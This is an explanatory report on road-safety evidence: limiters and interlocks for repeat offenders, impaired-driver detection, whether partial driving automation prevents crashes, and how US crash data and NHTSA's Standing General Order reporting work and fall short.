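Programs for repeat speeders are hard to evaluate because they enrol drivers who were recently caught, some of whom were just unlucky. Suppose a state has 8,000 careful drivers, each with a 5% chance of getting a speeding ticket in any year, and 1,000 habitual speeders, each with a 60% chance. In the first year, 400 careful drivers and 600 habitual speeders get tickets, and the state enrols all 1,000 in a program. Even if the program has no effect, only 20 of these careful drivers and 360 of the speeders get tickets the next year. The number of ticketed drivers in the program falls by 62% without anyone driving differently, because many of those enrolled were careful drivers who had been unlucky.

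This is regression to the mean. If the program instead gave everyone a device that halved the chance of a ticket, 190 drivers would offend in the second year. In a before-and-after comparison, the device would appear to cut offending by 81%. Comparing these drivers with similar drivers who had no device (190 offenders against 380) gives the correct figure of 50%.

Regression to the mean may explain part of one result in the New York evaluation. The city put speed limiters in 130 vehicles with a history of camera tickets or speeding alerts, and severe speeding fell by 49% in the following 30 days, but there were no comparison vehicles. The city chose 84 of the vehicles for their high number of alerts, and Yahoodik and colleagues don't say when those alerts occurred. If they came from the same month as the baseline, the baseline was unusually bad and some of the improvement would have happened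 anyway. But speeding by 1 to 11 mph rose slightly, and regression to the mean should have reduced that too, so the limiters probably caused most of the drop.

Yahoodik and colleagues also report that limiters helped the worst drivers most. In the main trial, 109 of the 115 vehicles with the worst records improved, compared with 89 of the 116 with the best. But this pattern would appear even without limiters, since a vehicle that has an unusually bad two months tends to do better in the next two. Splitting the comparison vehicles in the same way would show how much of the difference the limiters caused.

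### Alcohol interlocks

Random assignment solves this problem, and researchers have used it to test alcohol interlocks. An interlock requires a breath sample before the engine will start and more samples during the trip, so a sober friend can't start the car and leave. If the driver fails a sample during the trip, the device sets off an alarm and records the failure, but it doesn't shut off the engine.

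A Maryland trial that Kenneth Beck and colleagues published in 1999 randomly selected which of about 1,400 repeat drunk drivers entered an interlock program. Over the first year, 2.4% of the interlock group committed another alcohol-related traffic offence, compared with 6.7% of the others, a reduction of about 64%. Both groups had equally bad records at the start, so regression to the mean can't explain the gap. The difference disappeared after the interlocks came off, so the device restrained drivers only while it was installed.

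Evidence on crashes comes from comparing states. IIHS researchers linked laws that require interlocks for all convicted drunk drivers with about 16% fewer drunk drivers in fatal crashes. This design covers enough driving to count deaths, but it can't fully separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes in the same states.

### US laws on limiters for repeat speeders

American limiter programs borrow from interlocks, but they are much newer.

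| Place | Who gets a limiter | Status and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, DC | Drivers convicted of speeding or reckless driving | First US law, passed in 2024 |
| Virginia | Reckless drivers caught above 100 mph, and some repeat offenders | In force since July 2026 |
| New York City | Drivers with 16 speeding violations in 12 months | Passed in 2026; at least 12 months, rising to 24 and 36 for further offences |
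| Illinois | Drivers with two offences in a year | Signed in June 2026 |
| Washington State | Drivers with an excessive speeding or reckless driving violation | Starts in January 2029; three overrides a month |

*States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026) reports that Georgia, Maryland and New Mexico are also setting up programs, and that ten more states have introduced bills this year. About 100 Virginians have received a limiter so far. They must install one in every car they have permission to drive, and tampering can lead to jail. Insurance Journal's *Virginia Bill Requires Speed Limiting Devices on Reckless Drivers' Cars* (2025) describes a court order for the device as mandatory for reckless drivers above 100 mph, while WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* describes it as optional.

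US law doesn't require speed assistance in new cars. California's legislature passed a bill to require the advisory kind, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, according to BGR's *Multiple US States Are Considering Mandating Speed-Limiting Devices* (2026).

Hurd reports that offenders who can choose between a limiter and a license for commuting only tend to take the limiter. Those who do may differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups may not isolate the limiter's effect. New York's rule offers a better comparison, because drivers with 14 or 15 violations are probably much like those with 16 or 17, but only the second group must have a limiter. If their later records diverge, the limiter is the likely reason. The law should cover about 15,000 people, according to Streetsblog NYC's *City's In-House Program Proves Speed Governors Work* (2026), but only a fraction of them will be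 that close to the cut-off.

### Detecting drunk, drowsy and unresponsive drivers

Interlocks are used for drivers whom a court has already convicted. To cover all drivers, Congress ordered NHTSA in 2021 to require technology in new cars that detects impairment without any action by the driver and then prevents or limits driving. The technology can measure alcohol through breath or touch sensors, or infer impairment from the driver's eyes and the way the car moves.

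The deadline for a rule was November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. According to NHTSA's February report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), there was still no rule because no commercially available system detected drunk drivers both passively and accurately. The mandate remains in force. Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan That Could Stop You* (2026) reports that the House voted 268 to 164 in January 2026 against cutting off its funding.

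Accuracy is a problem because drunk trips are a tiny share of all trips. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year and 127 million episodes of drunk driving, about 1 trip in 1,800. A detector that was right 99.9% of the time for both sober and drunk drivers would stop about 127 million drunk trips and 227 million sober ones a year, so nearly two thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober. Even if drunk trips were ten times as common as the estimate, about 15% of the drivers it stopped would be sober. NHTSA gives a lower figure for errors, millions to tens of millions a year, but it knows of no technology that comes close to 99.9% accuracy.

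False alarms are less of a problem for drowsiness systems, which look for erratic steering, drifting or drooping eyelids and sound a warning that the driver can ignore. The EU requires these systems in new cars and has also required distraction warnings since July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). But a warning is a poor response to a drunk driver, and in 2024 NHTSA listed telling alcohol, drowsiness and distraction apart as an unsolved problem. The effect on crashes is hard to measure because police can seldom prove that a driver was tired.

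Some cars with partial automation also slow to a halt with their hazard lights flashing if the driver ignores a series of warnings. Steering, braking or pressing the accelerator usually cancels the stop. The car may stop in a live traffic lane, which NHTSA warns could have serious unintended consequences. Counting the stops that end safely doesn't show how many crashes the system prevented. That would require knowing what happens when drivers pass out in similar cars without it, and those events are seldom recorded unless the car crashes.

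### Objections to restraining the driver

Many people object to a car that overrules its driver. With the European systems, the driver is "always in full control of the driving speed", as the European Commission says, but this isn't true of hard limiters. The usual argument for using limiters on convicted drivers is that they are better than suspending licenses, because people can still drive to work and suspension often fails to keep them off the road. Governing cites research suggesting that 75% of people with suspended licenses drive anyway. This argument doesn't apply to drivers with clean records. In a survey that Yahoodik and colleagues cite, 64% of 1,802 Americans said they would accept a warning system, but only about half would accept one that prevented speeding.

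A more practical objection is that limiters can apply the wrong speed limit. Hurd reports that some limiters in Virginia have placed cars on the wrong road, so a car on a 65 mph highway could get the 35 mph cap for a street beside it. New York had the same problem where roads run parallel or on top of each other, and its staff corrected the map by hand. A city can do this for its own fleet more easily than a state can for offenders who may drive anywhere.

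Drivers may also need to accelerate to merge or to get out of danger. Supporters of limiters reply that drivers can override the devices, which never brake, so the car coasts down to the cap. That works when the map is right, but with a wrong map, Virginia's extra 5 mph would get the car in Hurd's example up to only 40 mph on a 65 mph highway.

Even with a correct map, a speed-limited car may be slower than the traffic around it. Keith Kerman, who helps run New York's program, told Streetsblog NYC that "the biggest challenge is you're going the speed limit and nobody else is". Slower cars could be hit from behind more often, which would offset some of the benefit. Those crashes wouldn't show up in measurements of the limited car's speed.

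## Does partial automation prevent crashes beyond what emergency braking prevents?

No study has shown that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that emergency braking prevents. Cars with partial automation do crash less often than cars with no driver assistance, but the ones researchers have studied also have automatic emergency braking, which could account for most of the gap. The evidence comes mainly from early systems and is too limited to rule out either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

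### Why it might help, and why it might hurt

Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed the driver chooses and slows to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead, with lane centering, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. An emergency system acts only when a crash is near, but continuous control could keep the danger from developing, for example by maintaining a long gap that leaves more room when traffic suddenly stops. In studies that Cicchino reviews in the 2024 IIHS paper on partial automation, drivers using adaptive cruise control tailgated less, braked hard less often and changed lanes less.

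Any extra benefit has to come from preventing crashes that emergency braking misses, such as those at very high speed or with a motorcycle or truck ahead. But partial automation relies on similar cameras and radar, so it may miss the same hazards.

Partial automation creates a danger because the driver has to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, notes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that decades of research in several industries have found people to be bad at monitoring automation. Several studies of everyday driving have found that people using partial automation handle phones and screens more, and look away from the road for longer, than when they drive manually. Some drivers misuse it on purpose. In a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the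 driver was playing a game on a phone.

An inattentive driver also takes over late. At 70 mph a car covers about 100 feet a second, so a driver who needs three seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake travels about 300 feet before the car starts to slow.

### The Nissan and BMW study

Cicchino tested the net result of these effects with police-reported crashes from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. The cars were Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, some with ProPILOT Assist, and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, some with Driving Assistant Plus. Both systems required hands on the wheel. The analysis covered only crashes on freeways, where drivers mostly use partial automation, and only the types it might prevent, which are running into the vehicle ahead and leaving the lane unintentionally.

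Cicchino estimated miles from odometer readings and compared the cars with a negative binomial regression. This method models a group's expected number of crashes as its miles multiplied by a base rate and by a ratio for each characteristic, such as the driver's age or a feature of the car. The ratio for a feature is therefore the rate ratio with the other characteristics held equal. The negative binomial form allows crash counts to vary more between groups than they would by chance alone.

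Every Rogue with ProPILOT also had automatic braking and lane departure prevention, so the fair comparison is with Rogues that had only the relevant emergency feature. These are the rate ratios.

| Crash type | Road | ProPILOT against the emergency feature alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle ahead | Freeways | 0.74 | 0.55 to 1.00 |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | Limits of 35 mph or less | 0.57 | 0.41 to 0.80 |
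| Leaving the lane | Freeways | 0.75 | 0.56 to 1.00 |
| Leaving the lane | Limits of 35 mph or less | 0.69 | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| Leaving the lane | Freeways, in the dark | 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.94 |

Cars with ProPILOT had a rate of these crashes a quarter lower on freeways, but the gap was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom switch the system on and its lane centering works only behind another vehicle. Crash rates on slow roads should therefore be nearly the same with and without ProPILOT, a ratio of about 1. The actual ratio of 0.57 means that something else about these cars or their owners lowers their crash rate, presumably on freeways too.

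Better headlights are one possible explanation. According to IIHS (2024), Rogues of those years had headlights rated poor unless the buyer paid for a premium package, and cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better ones. This would explain why the gap in lane departures was widest in the dark. But IIHS estimates that cars with acceptable headlights have about 15% fewer single-vehicle crashes at night than cars with poor ones, which is too little to account for a 43% gap. Headlights should also matter less for rear-end crashes, since the vehicle ahead has taillights. The people who paid extra for ProPILOT may also have been more careful drivers.

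Cicchino also had only each group's total mileage, not its mileage by road type, so the freeway rate is freeway crashes divided by all miles. Suppose Rogues without ProPILOT do 30% of their miles on freeways and 40% on slow roads, while those with it do 36% and 32%. Even if the system did nothing, cars with it would seem to crash 20% more often on freeways and 20% less often on slow roads. A true freeway ratio of 0.62 would then appear as 0.74, so the study could be missing a real benefit. But for this to explain the whole slow-road result, the share of driving done on slow roads would have to be 43% lower for ProPILOT owners than for other Rogue owners, which seems like a lot for people driving the same model.

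For the BMWs, Cicchino could study only lane departure crashes, because the cars with partial automation also had better automatic braking. The ratio for partial automation compared with lane departure prevention alone was 0.89, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.17.

Cicchino lists further limits. The data didn't show whether a system was on at the time of a crash, or how often owners used it. Crash counts were small, with only 73 freeway rear-end crashes among Rogues with ProPILOT. Both carmakers have since replaced these systems. Because of these limits, the study doesn't establish that partial automation is useless. The paper concludes only that there is "no convincing evidence" of a safety benefit.

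### How much could it prevent at best?

Even a perfect partial automation system would prevent only a small share of crashes if drivers used it just on interstates. According to Cicchino, interstates carried 26% of US miles in 2021 but had 10% of crashes, and rear-end crashes and unintentional lane departures on interstates made up 6% of all police-reported crashes. If drivers used partial automation for half of interstate miles, and these crashes were spread evenly over those miles, it could prevent at most 3% of police-reported crashes (0.06 × 0.5).

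Emergency systems would already prevent some of that 3%. If they prevented a third of those crashes, the remaining ones would make up 2% of the total. If partial automation then prevented one in five of those, it would prevent 0.4% of all crashes. Automatic braking, by comparison, prevents perhaps an eighth of all crashes.

The share of deaths is similar. Moore (2025), in *ADAS and Automated Driving*, a presentation to insurance regulators, estimates that the target crashes accounted for 7% of US road deaths in 2022. NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025 (Axios, *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims*, 2026). If the 7% share still holds, preventing half of the deaths in target crashes would save about 1,300 lives a year, which is worthwhile even though it is a small percentage of all road deaths.

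The ceiling on benefits would rise if drivers used these systems widely on other roads, but so far they mostly don't. In a study of General Motors (GM) cars whose Super Cruise also worked on divided highways with intersections, only 6% of the miles with the system on were on those roads. The ceiling does not limit the crashes these systems could add if drivers stop paying attention.

### Insurance claims

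Insurers record many more crashes than the police do. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, collects claims from companies that insure 85% of private passenger vehicles in the US. In 2021 it measured claims per insured vehicle year for the same Nissans and BMWs. The most useful figure is for property damage liability, which pays for damage the insured driver does to other people's property, as in a typical rear-end crash.

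Automatic braking with a collision warning cut these claims by 8% for the Rogue and 13% for the BMWs. On the Rogue, neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT reduced them further. The reduction was 25% for BMWs that also had adaptive cruise control, but those cars also had better automatic braking. Adding lane centering to the BMWs brought no further statistically significant reduction.

HLDI's claims data don't include the type of road or whether the system was on, and they contain many parking-lot scrapes that partial automation couldn't affect. The claims results agree with the police data, but they would probably look much the same even if partial automation had a small benefit on freeways.

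Claims data can show the effects of other features, however. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) summarises HLDI's study of 2015 to 2023 Mazdas, which compared six packages of features. Automatic braking alone cut property damage claims by 13%, and the best package cut claims by up to 39%, according to CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026). The packages that HLDI (2025) describes add features such as lane departure prevention, pedestrian braking and automatic braking in reverse. The second package adds adaptive cruise control together with lane warnings and automatic high beams, so the study can't isolate the effect of adaptive cruise control. None of the six packages adds lane centering.

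### Super Cruise and the problem of knowing when it was on

A better study would count crashes and miles only while the system is driving. GM can do this because its cars report to the company when Super Cruise is on. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving on roads GM has mapped, while a camera monitors the driver's face.

Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System*, matched Cadillacs to police reports from 12 states. GM paid for the study and employs some of its authors. They found only 11 crashes of the relevant types involving cars equipped with Super Cruise on compatible roads. For eight of them, GM's records showed whether the system was on. It had been on at or near the time of one crash, compared with about 1.4 expected if it made no difference, given that owners used it for about 18% of their driving on such roads.

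One crash with Super Cruise on, against an expected 1.4, is no evidence either way. Eight crashes were too few to show a benefit, even from a perfect system. With a perfect system, none of the eight would have happened while it was on, but if Super Cruise had no effect, there would still be about a 20% chance (0.82⁸) of the same result.

Leslie and colleagues also compared these Cadillacs, whether or not Super Cruise was on, with others that had the same emergency features but no Super Cruise. They used crashes in which the car was hit from behind as the measure of exposure. The odds ratio was 0.59 (interval 0.13 to 2.60) for running into the vehicle ahead and 1.58 (0.69 to 3.61) for sideswipes, so both results are compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm.

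Low use makes this design impractical for small fleets. If Super Cruise prevented 20% of relevant crashes while it was on, and owners used it for 20% of their miles, cars with it would have only 4% fewer relevant crashes overall. Leslie and colleagues calculated that reliably detecting this reduction would take about 14,500 crashes if a quarter of the cars had Super Cruise, but their largest test of this kind had 73.

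The later study, *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System* by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, included other divided highways and followed 5,829 cars from model year 2021 for ten months. Owners drove 2.8 million miles with Super Cruise on, and none of the cars sent GM an automatic crash notification during those miles. Zero events over that distance is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million miles, which is above the national rate of 0.97 airbag crashes per million miles off the interstates, and freeways are safer than other roads.

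LeBlanc and colleagues therefore also measured hard braking. They compared trips by the same car over the same stretch of road at similar times, with and without Super Cruise. With the system on, hard braking was 37% less frequent in light traffic and 22% less frequent in heavier traffic. The matching is important because drivers use the system more in easy conditions, so a simple comparison of miles with and without it would mix its effect with that of lighter traffic and drier roads. The odds of using it were about twice as high in free-flowing traffic and outside cities, and 1.67 times as high when it wasn't raining.

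Hard braking is a doubtful proxy for crashes here, though, because a car brakes hard less often both when it keeps a safe distance and when its driver isn't looking. In the two fatal Ford crashes described below, neither the driver nor the car braked at all.

GM now has far more data. It says its customers have driven 1 billion hands-free miles with Super Cruise, nearly half of them in the year to April 2026. Interstates have about 10% of the country's crashes on 26% of its miles, or very roughly 1.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 1,300 police-reported crashes over the same distance, which is plenty for a serious comparison. But GM's (2026) announcement of its latest crash study with the University of Michigan, which covered 12 million vehicles, described emergency features and gave no result for Super Cruise. Tesla publishes crash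 rates for miles driven with its system on, but those figures have other problems.

Regulators could also collect the data themselves. Since July 2024, the European Union has required all new passenger cars to have crash recorders that store the status of safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. According to the NTSB, this requirement effectively covers partial automation too. NHTSA considered a similar requirement but dropped it from its agenda in 2025. Researchers could use the recorders to count crashes that happened with partial automation on, but they would still need the miles driven with it on to calculate a crash rate.

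### Two crashes and the driver monitor

The NTSB's 2026 report describes two crashes that show how supervision fails. In both, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E driving hands-free on BlueCruise at night hit vehicles stopped in a freeway lane. In San Antonio the Ford was travelling at about 75 mph and killed one driver. In Philadelphia it was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and killed two. The Ford's driver in Philadelphia was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone.

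The Mach-E's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is going faster than 65 mph, because Ford worried that it might mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped vehicle and brake unnecessarily. Automatic emergency braking can act at those speeds, but it needs a high degree of certainty, and Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect current systems to reach it in conditions like these. The driver was therefore the only real safeguard. In both cases an attentive driver had a chance to avoid the stopped vehicle, since the driver just ahead had swerved around it.

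BlueCruise warns a driver who looks away from the road for five continuous seconds. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the car's central screen for four seconds in total and at the road for one, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less. Each glance at the road reset the timer, so no warning came. The Philadelphia driver seemed to be looking ahead. When investigators tested a similar car, its camera couldn't distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held on top of the steering wheel.

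Two crashes are too few to establish a crash rate, and distracted or drunk drivers also hit stopped cars without automation. But these crashes show that a car can meet a reasonable-sounding standard for driver monitoring and still fail to detect that the driver has stopped supervising.

IIHS had already begun to rate these safeguards. Its engineers check whether a system detects when the driver looks down or holds something, adds a second kind of warning within 10 seconds and a third within 20, and starts to slow the car within 35 seconds if the driver doesn't respond. They also check whether the system works with seat belts undone or automatic braking switched off. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (IIHS, 2024) rated one of the 14 systems acceptable (Lexus Teammate), two marginal and 11 poor.

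The Mach-E was among the poor ones, although BlueCruise met every requirement for attention reminders. The test driver looked away continuously, while the driver in San Antonio kept glancing back. Euro NCAP's requirements are closer to the San Antonio case, because a car can earn a top rating only if it detects repeated short glances that add up.

Small design choices may also affect attention. When the driver makes a small steering correction, BlueCruise and ProPILOT stay on, whereas Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop centering the car, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. In an online IIHS survey of 1,260 owners, those whose systems stayed on were 40 to 48% less likely to say they take their hands off the wheel, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. But owners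 choose their cars, so the two groups may have differed already, and their answers may not match what they do on the road.

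## Where do the crash data come from, and what is missing from them?

Crash rates for human drivers come from police reports and traffic counts. Police records miss more than half of minor crashes, but fairly good estimates of miles driven are available. Crash rates for automated vehicles start from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. These reports include scrapes that few people would mention to the police, but they don't include mileage.

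### How human crashes get into the records

When US police attend a crash, an officer fills in a state form describing the vehicles, the road, the weather and the injuries. The officer rates injuries on a five-point scale called KABCO: killed (K), suspected serious injury (A), suspected minor injury (B), possible injury (C) and no apparent injury (O). These ratings are made at the roadside, so someone recorded as uninjured may be in hospital the next day. Each state sets its own threshold for a reportable crash, often around $1,000 of damage, and police in some large cities don't attend crashes in which nobody is hurt.

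NHTSA builds two national databases from these forms. The Fatality Analysis Reporting System covers every crash on a public road in which someone dies within 30 days. The Crash Report Sampling System covers crashes of all severities by drawing roughly 50,000 police reports a year from selected areas and weighting them to represent the country. The figure of 5.9 million crashes in 2022 is therefore an estimate. The sample is too small to give a crash rate for a single city, and Teoh and colleagues took the human-driver data for their robotaxi comparison from state databases instead.

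### Crashes that the police never record

In a 2023 study of what crashes cost the country, NHTSA's economists estimate that about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries never enter police records. The estimates rest largely on a national telephone survey in which people said whether they had reported their recent crashes to the police.

Dividing a police-reported rate by these percentages gives an estimate of the true rate. The national rate in 2022 was 4.10 police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles, of which 1.21 were in injury crashes and 2.89 were not. If police record 40% of damage-only crashes, the true rate for those is 2.89/0.40, or about 7.2. If they record 68% of injury crashes, the true rate is 1.21/0.68, or about 1.8. The total is 9.0, near the low end of the 8.9 to 19.8 that Scanlon and colleagues give for any contact. Studies that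 put cameras in ordinary people's cars tend to find more minor contacts than surveys do, probably because people forget a scraped bumper or never notice it.

The correction can reverse the result. Suppose a robotaxi fleet reports every contact and has 5 per million miles. That is 22% higher than the uncorrected human rate of 4.10, but 44% lower than the corrected rate of 9.0 and 75% lower than 19.8. Comparisons of more severe crashes are more trustworthy because few injuries serious enough for an ambulance go unrecorded, and almost no deaths do. The 60% and 32% are national averages. A city whose police ignore minor crashes will have a larger share of crashes unrecorded, so applying the national figures there understates how often its human drivers crash.

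### How many miles people drive

No one records how far each person drives, so researchers estimate total mileage from traffic counts. State highway departments use sensors in or beside the road to count vehicles and send the results to the Federal Highway Administration. If 10,000 vehicles a day travel a two-mile stretch, they cover 20,000 miles a day, or 7.3 million a year. Some sensors run permanently, but on many roads states count traffic for only a day or two every few years and adjust the result for the season.

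Traffic estimates are best for interstates, which have the most sensors, and weakest for small local streets, where states often count traffic on only a sample and extrapolate. Robotaxis do much of their driving on such streets. Traffic counts also don't record who was driving, so they can't be used to separate sober drivers from drunk ones or careful drivers from reckless ones.

### Who must report under the Standing General Order

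The Standing General Order (SGO) is an instruction that NHTSA issued to a list of named companies in June 2021 and has since amended three times. The list now has 106 names, including nearly every carmaker selling in the US, robotaxi and robot-truck developers, and suppliers such as Nvidia and Bosch. Car owners, dealers and public bodies do not have to report crashes under the order.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, sets the current crash-reporting requirements. They are stricter for automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) than for Level 2 driver assistance.

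| Worst outcome of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs a tow | No report | Within 5 days |
| Damage above $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
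| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle struck the automated one | No report | No report |

The airbag deployment, tow or injury can involve any vehicle or person in the crash, and the automated vehicle doesn't have to touch anything. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the car behind swerves into a third car, the company must report the crash, provided it meets one of the criteria in the table.

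The five days start when the company receives notice of a crash, whether or not it has checked the information. Notice can be a signal from the car, a lawsuit, a news story or a customer's complaint. Fines for late, incomplete or untruthful reports can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the program, NHTSA expects about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports and 5,400 automated-vehicle reports a year.

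### Thirty seconds before the crash

A crash counts if the system was on at any moment from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A failed attempt to switch the system on within that time is also enough. A car at 70 mph covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds, so the data may include a crash in which a driver switched off partial automation, took an exit and hit a car at the bottom of the ramp, although the system played no part in it.

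Counting only crashes with the system on at impact would instead miss some crashes that began while it was driving. A driver who sees the car heading for a barrier will probably grab the wheel, which switches many systems off, and the crash would then not be counted. NHTSA keeps the 30-second window to allow for the handover between car and driver, and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car is in control. The agency also wants new reports to remain comparable with old ones. Carmakers want five seconds, which Tesla already uses in its published safety figures.

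In its comment on the renewal, IIHS (2026) proposes keeping the wide window but adding one field to the form companies already fill in, for the level of automation in use immediately before impact. Researchers could then count crashes by the wide window or by the level in use just before impact, which would settle most of the dispute.

### What changed in June 2025

Before the third amendment, companies had one day to report a death, a trip to hospital or a crash with a pedestrian or cyclist, and ten days to update the report. They had to report Level 2 crashes in which the only serious outcome was a tow, and every automated-vehicle crash, however small. They also had to file a monthly report when they had no crashes to report.

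According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, though the agency often didn't follow up until days later. Companies usually phoned about the most notable crashes anyway. NHTSA also stopped requiring most duplicate reports, such as those from both the software's developer and the company operating the car. It estimates that the annual paperwork fell from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

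Crash counts from before and after the June 2025 amendment are not directly comparable. If a robotaxi company had 100 reportable crashes a year under the old version, and 30 of them were low-damage hits by other drivers, its count would fall to 70 with no change in the driving. Because the removed crashes are mostly ones in which the other driver hit the robotaxi, the robotaxi will be the striking vehicle in a larger share of the remaining reports, even if its driving is no worse.

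The $1,000 threshold may filter out fewer minor crashes than it seems to. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers selling in the US, points out that a small fender bender can easily cost more than that when the bumper contains sensors. A human driver with the same dent in an older car might pay $400 for the repair and not report the crash.

### Miles and near misses

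The order doesn't require companies to say how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA therefore warns on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page, where anyone can download the reports, that it hasn't adjusted the counts for exposure.

Unless a crash follows, crash reports don't cover a vehicle that runs a red light, passes a stopped school bus, blocks a fire engine or halts in a traffic lane. These events are far more common than crashes, so they could reveal a problem long before anyone is hurt.

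NHTSA leaves all this out because the order exists to find defects. It describes the order as an early warning mechanism, not a tool for comparing companies, and says that requiring mileage would change the order's focus and add to the reporting burden. Investigators can still demand mileage from a company once they have opened a case. This design is reasonable for finding defects, because a single report of a car steering into a barrier can justify an investigation whatever the mileage. But the order is also the only national source of data on crashes involving automated vehicles, so researchers and journalists use it to compare companies anyway.

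Even counting crashes from the file is awkward. One crash may have several reports with different details, and the codes that should link them are sometimes missing. Companies have labelled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and automated driving systems as Level 2. IIHS dropped a quarter of the unique records it examined because they weren't crashes, didn't happen on a public road, or involved a vehicle that a person was driving. Teoh and colleagues judged the rest from the companies' descriptions, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow.

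### Companies report only what they learn

Robotaxi companies monitor their fleets closely, so they learn of nearly every contact. Carmakers sell Level 2 cars to the public, and some of those cars send little or no data back. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 serious crashes with Level 2 systems on. If the first learns of 95 through data from its cars and the second learns of 15 from customers, the first appears about six times as dangerous.

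A manufacturer's own data collection can miss even fatal crashes, as it did with the two fatal BlueCruise crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it hadn't set up that program to detect crashes. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of the first crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the second a month later when federal investigators called.

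Tesla is at the other extreme, since its cars report crashes automatically. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, a running investigation by a trade news site, calculates that Tesla files about 85% of all Level 2 reports. Electrek acknowledges that Tesla owners probably also drive more miles with such systems than any other carmaker's customers. The 85% is almost useless for comparing Tesla's systems with others unless we also know the mileage and how many crashes the other carmakers missed.

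A company may report a crash late even when it knows about it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, opened an audit because the company had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. Counts of recent crashes will therefore be too low until the late reports arrive.

### Redacted crash details

A company may claim that three parts of a crash report are confidential business information: the version of the system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. To do so, it marks the passage and sends NHTSA a letter justifying the claim. NHTSA then withholds the material unless its chief counsel rejects the claim.

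The written account is the most important of the three because it is the only one that explains what happened. Without it, a reader may learn that a car with Level 2 on hit a fixed object at 45 mph, but not whether the driver had just taken over. According to Electrek, Tesla redacts the account in virtually all its Level 2 reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none.

Electrek has tried to work around this by matching the remaining details, such as the city, month, speed and time of day, to local news stories. By mid-October 2026 it had matched nine fatal crashes whose news coverage hadn't mentioned driver assistance. In one, a Tesla was stopped in a live lane of Interstate 4 in Florida when a truck hit it from behind and killed the driver. State troopers couldn't explain why it had stopped. Tesla reported that the system was on at the time, but that doesn't prove the system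 stopped the car, since the driver might have fallen ill. The redacted account could help settle the question. Electrek openly campaigns against Tesla's redactions, and its cases aren't a representative sample, but its matching method is simple enough for others to check.

According to The Drive, Tesla argues that competitors could use the details to judge how well its hardware and software work. A court largely accepted this argument after The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the records. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that in the spring a federal judge let the crash accounts and version data stay secret because releasing them would cause competitive harm. The judge found that NHTSA had not shown any harm from disclosing whether a car was within its intended conditions.

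The robotaxi reports are a partial exception. Tesla had also redacted those, but Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that the company published all 17 accounts in 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that remote operators were driving in at least two of the crashes, and that one of them drove up a curb and into a metal fence. Until the accounts were published, anyone counting the reports would have blamed the software for crashes that remote operators had caused.

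### The 2026 renewal and the proposals for change

Federal agencies need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect information from companies. The approval for the order began in March 2023 and lasted three years. NHTSA proposed a renewal in March 2026 and received 14 comments, most of them supportive. In May it decided to keep the order unchanged and asked the budget office for another three years. The order itself runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. It also plans to seek comment on how to assess automated vehicles' safety, including which measures could track it.

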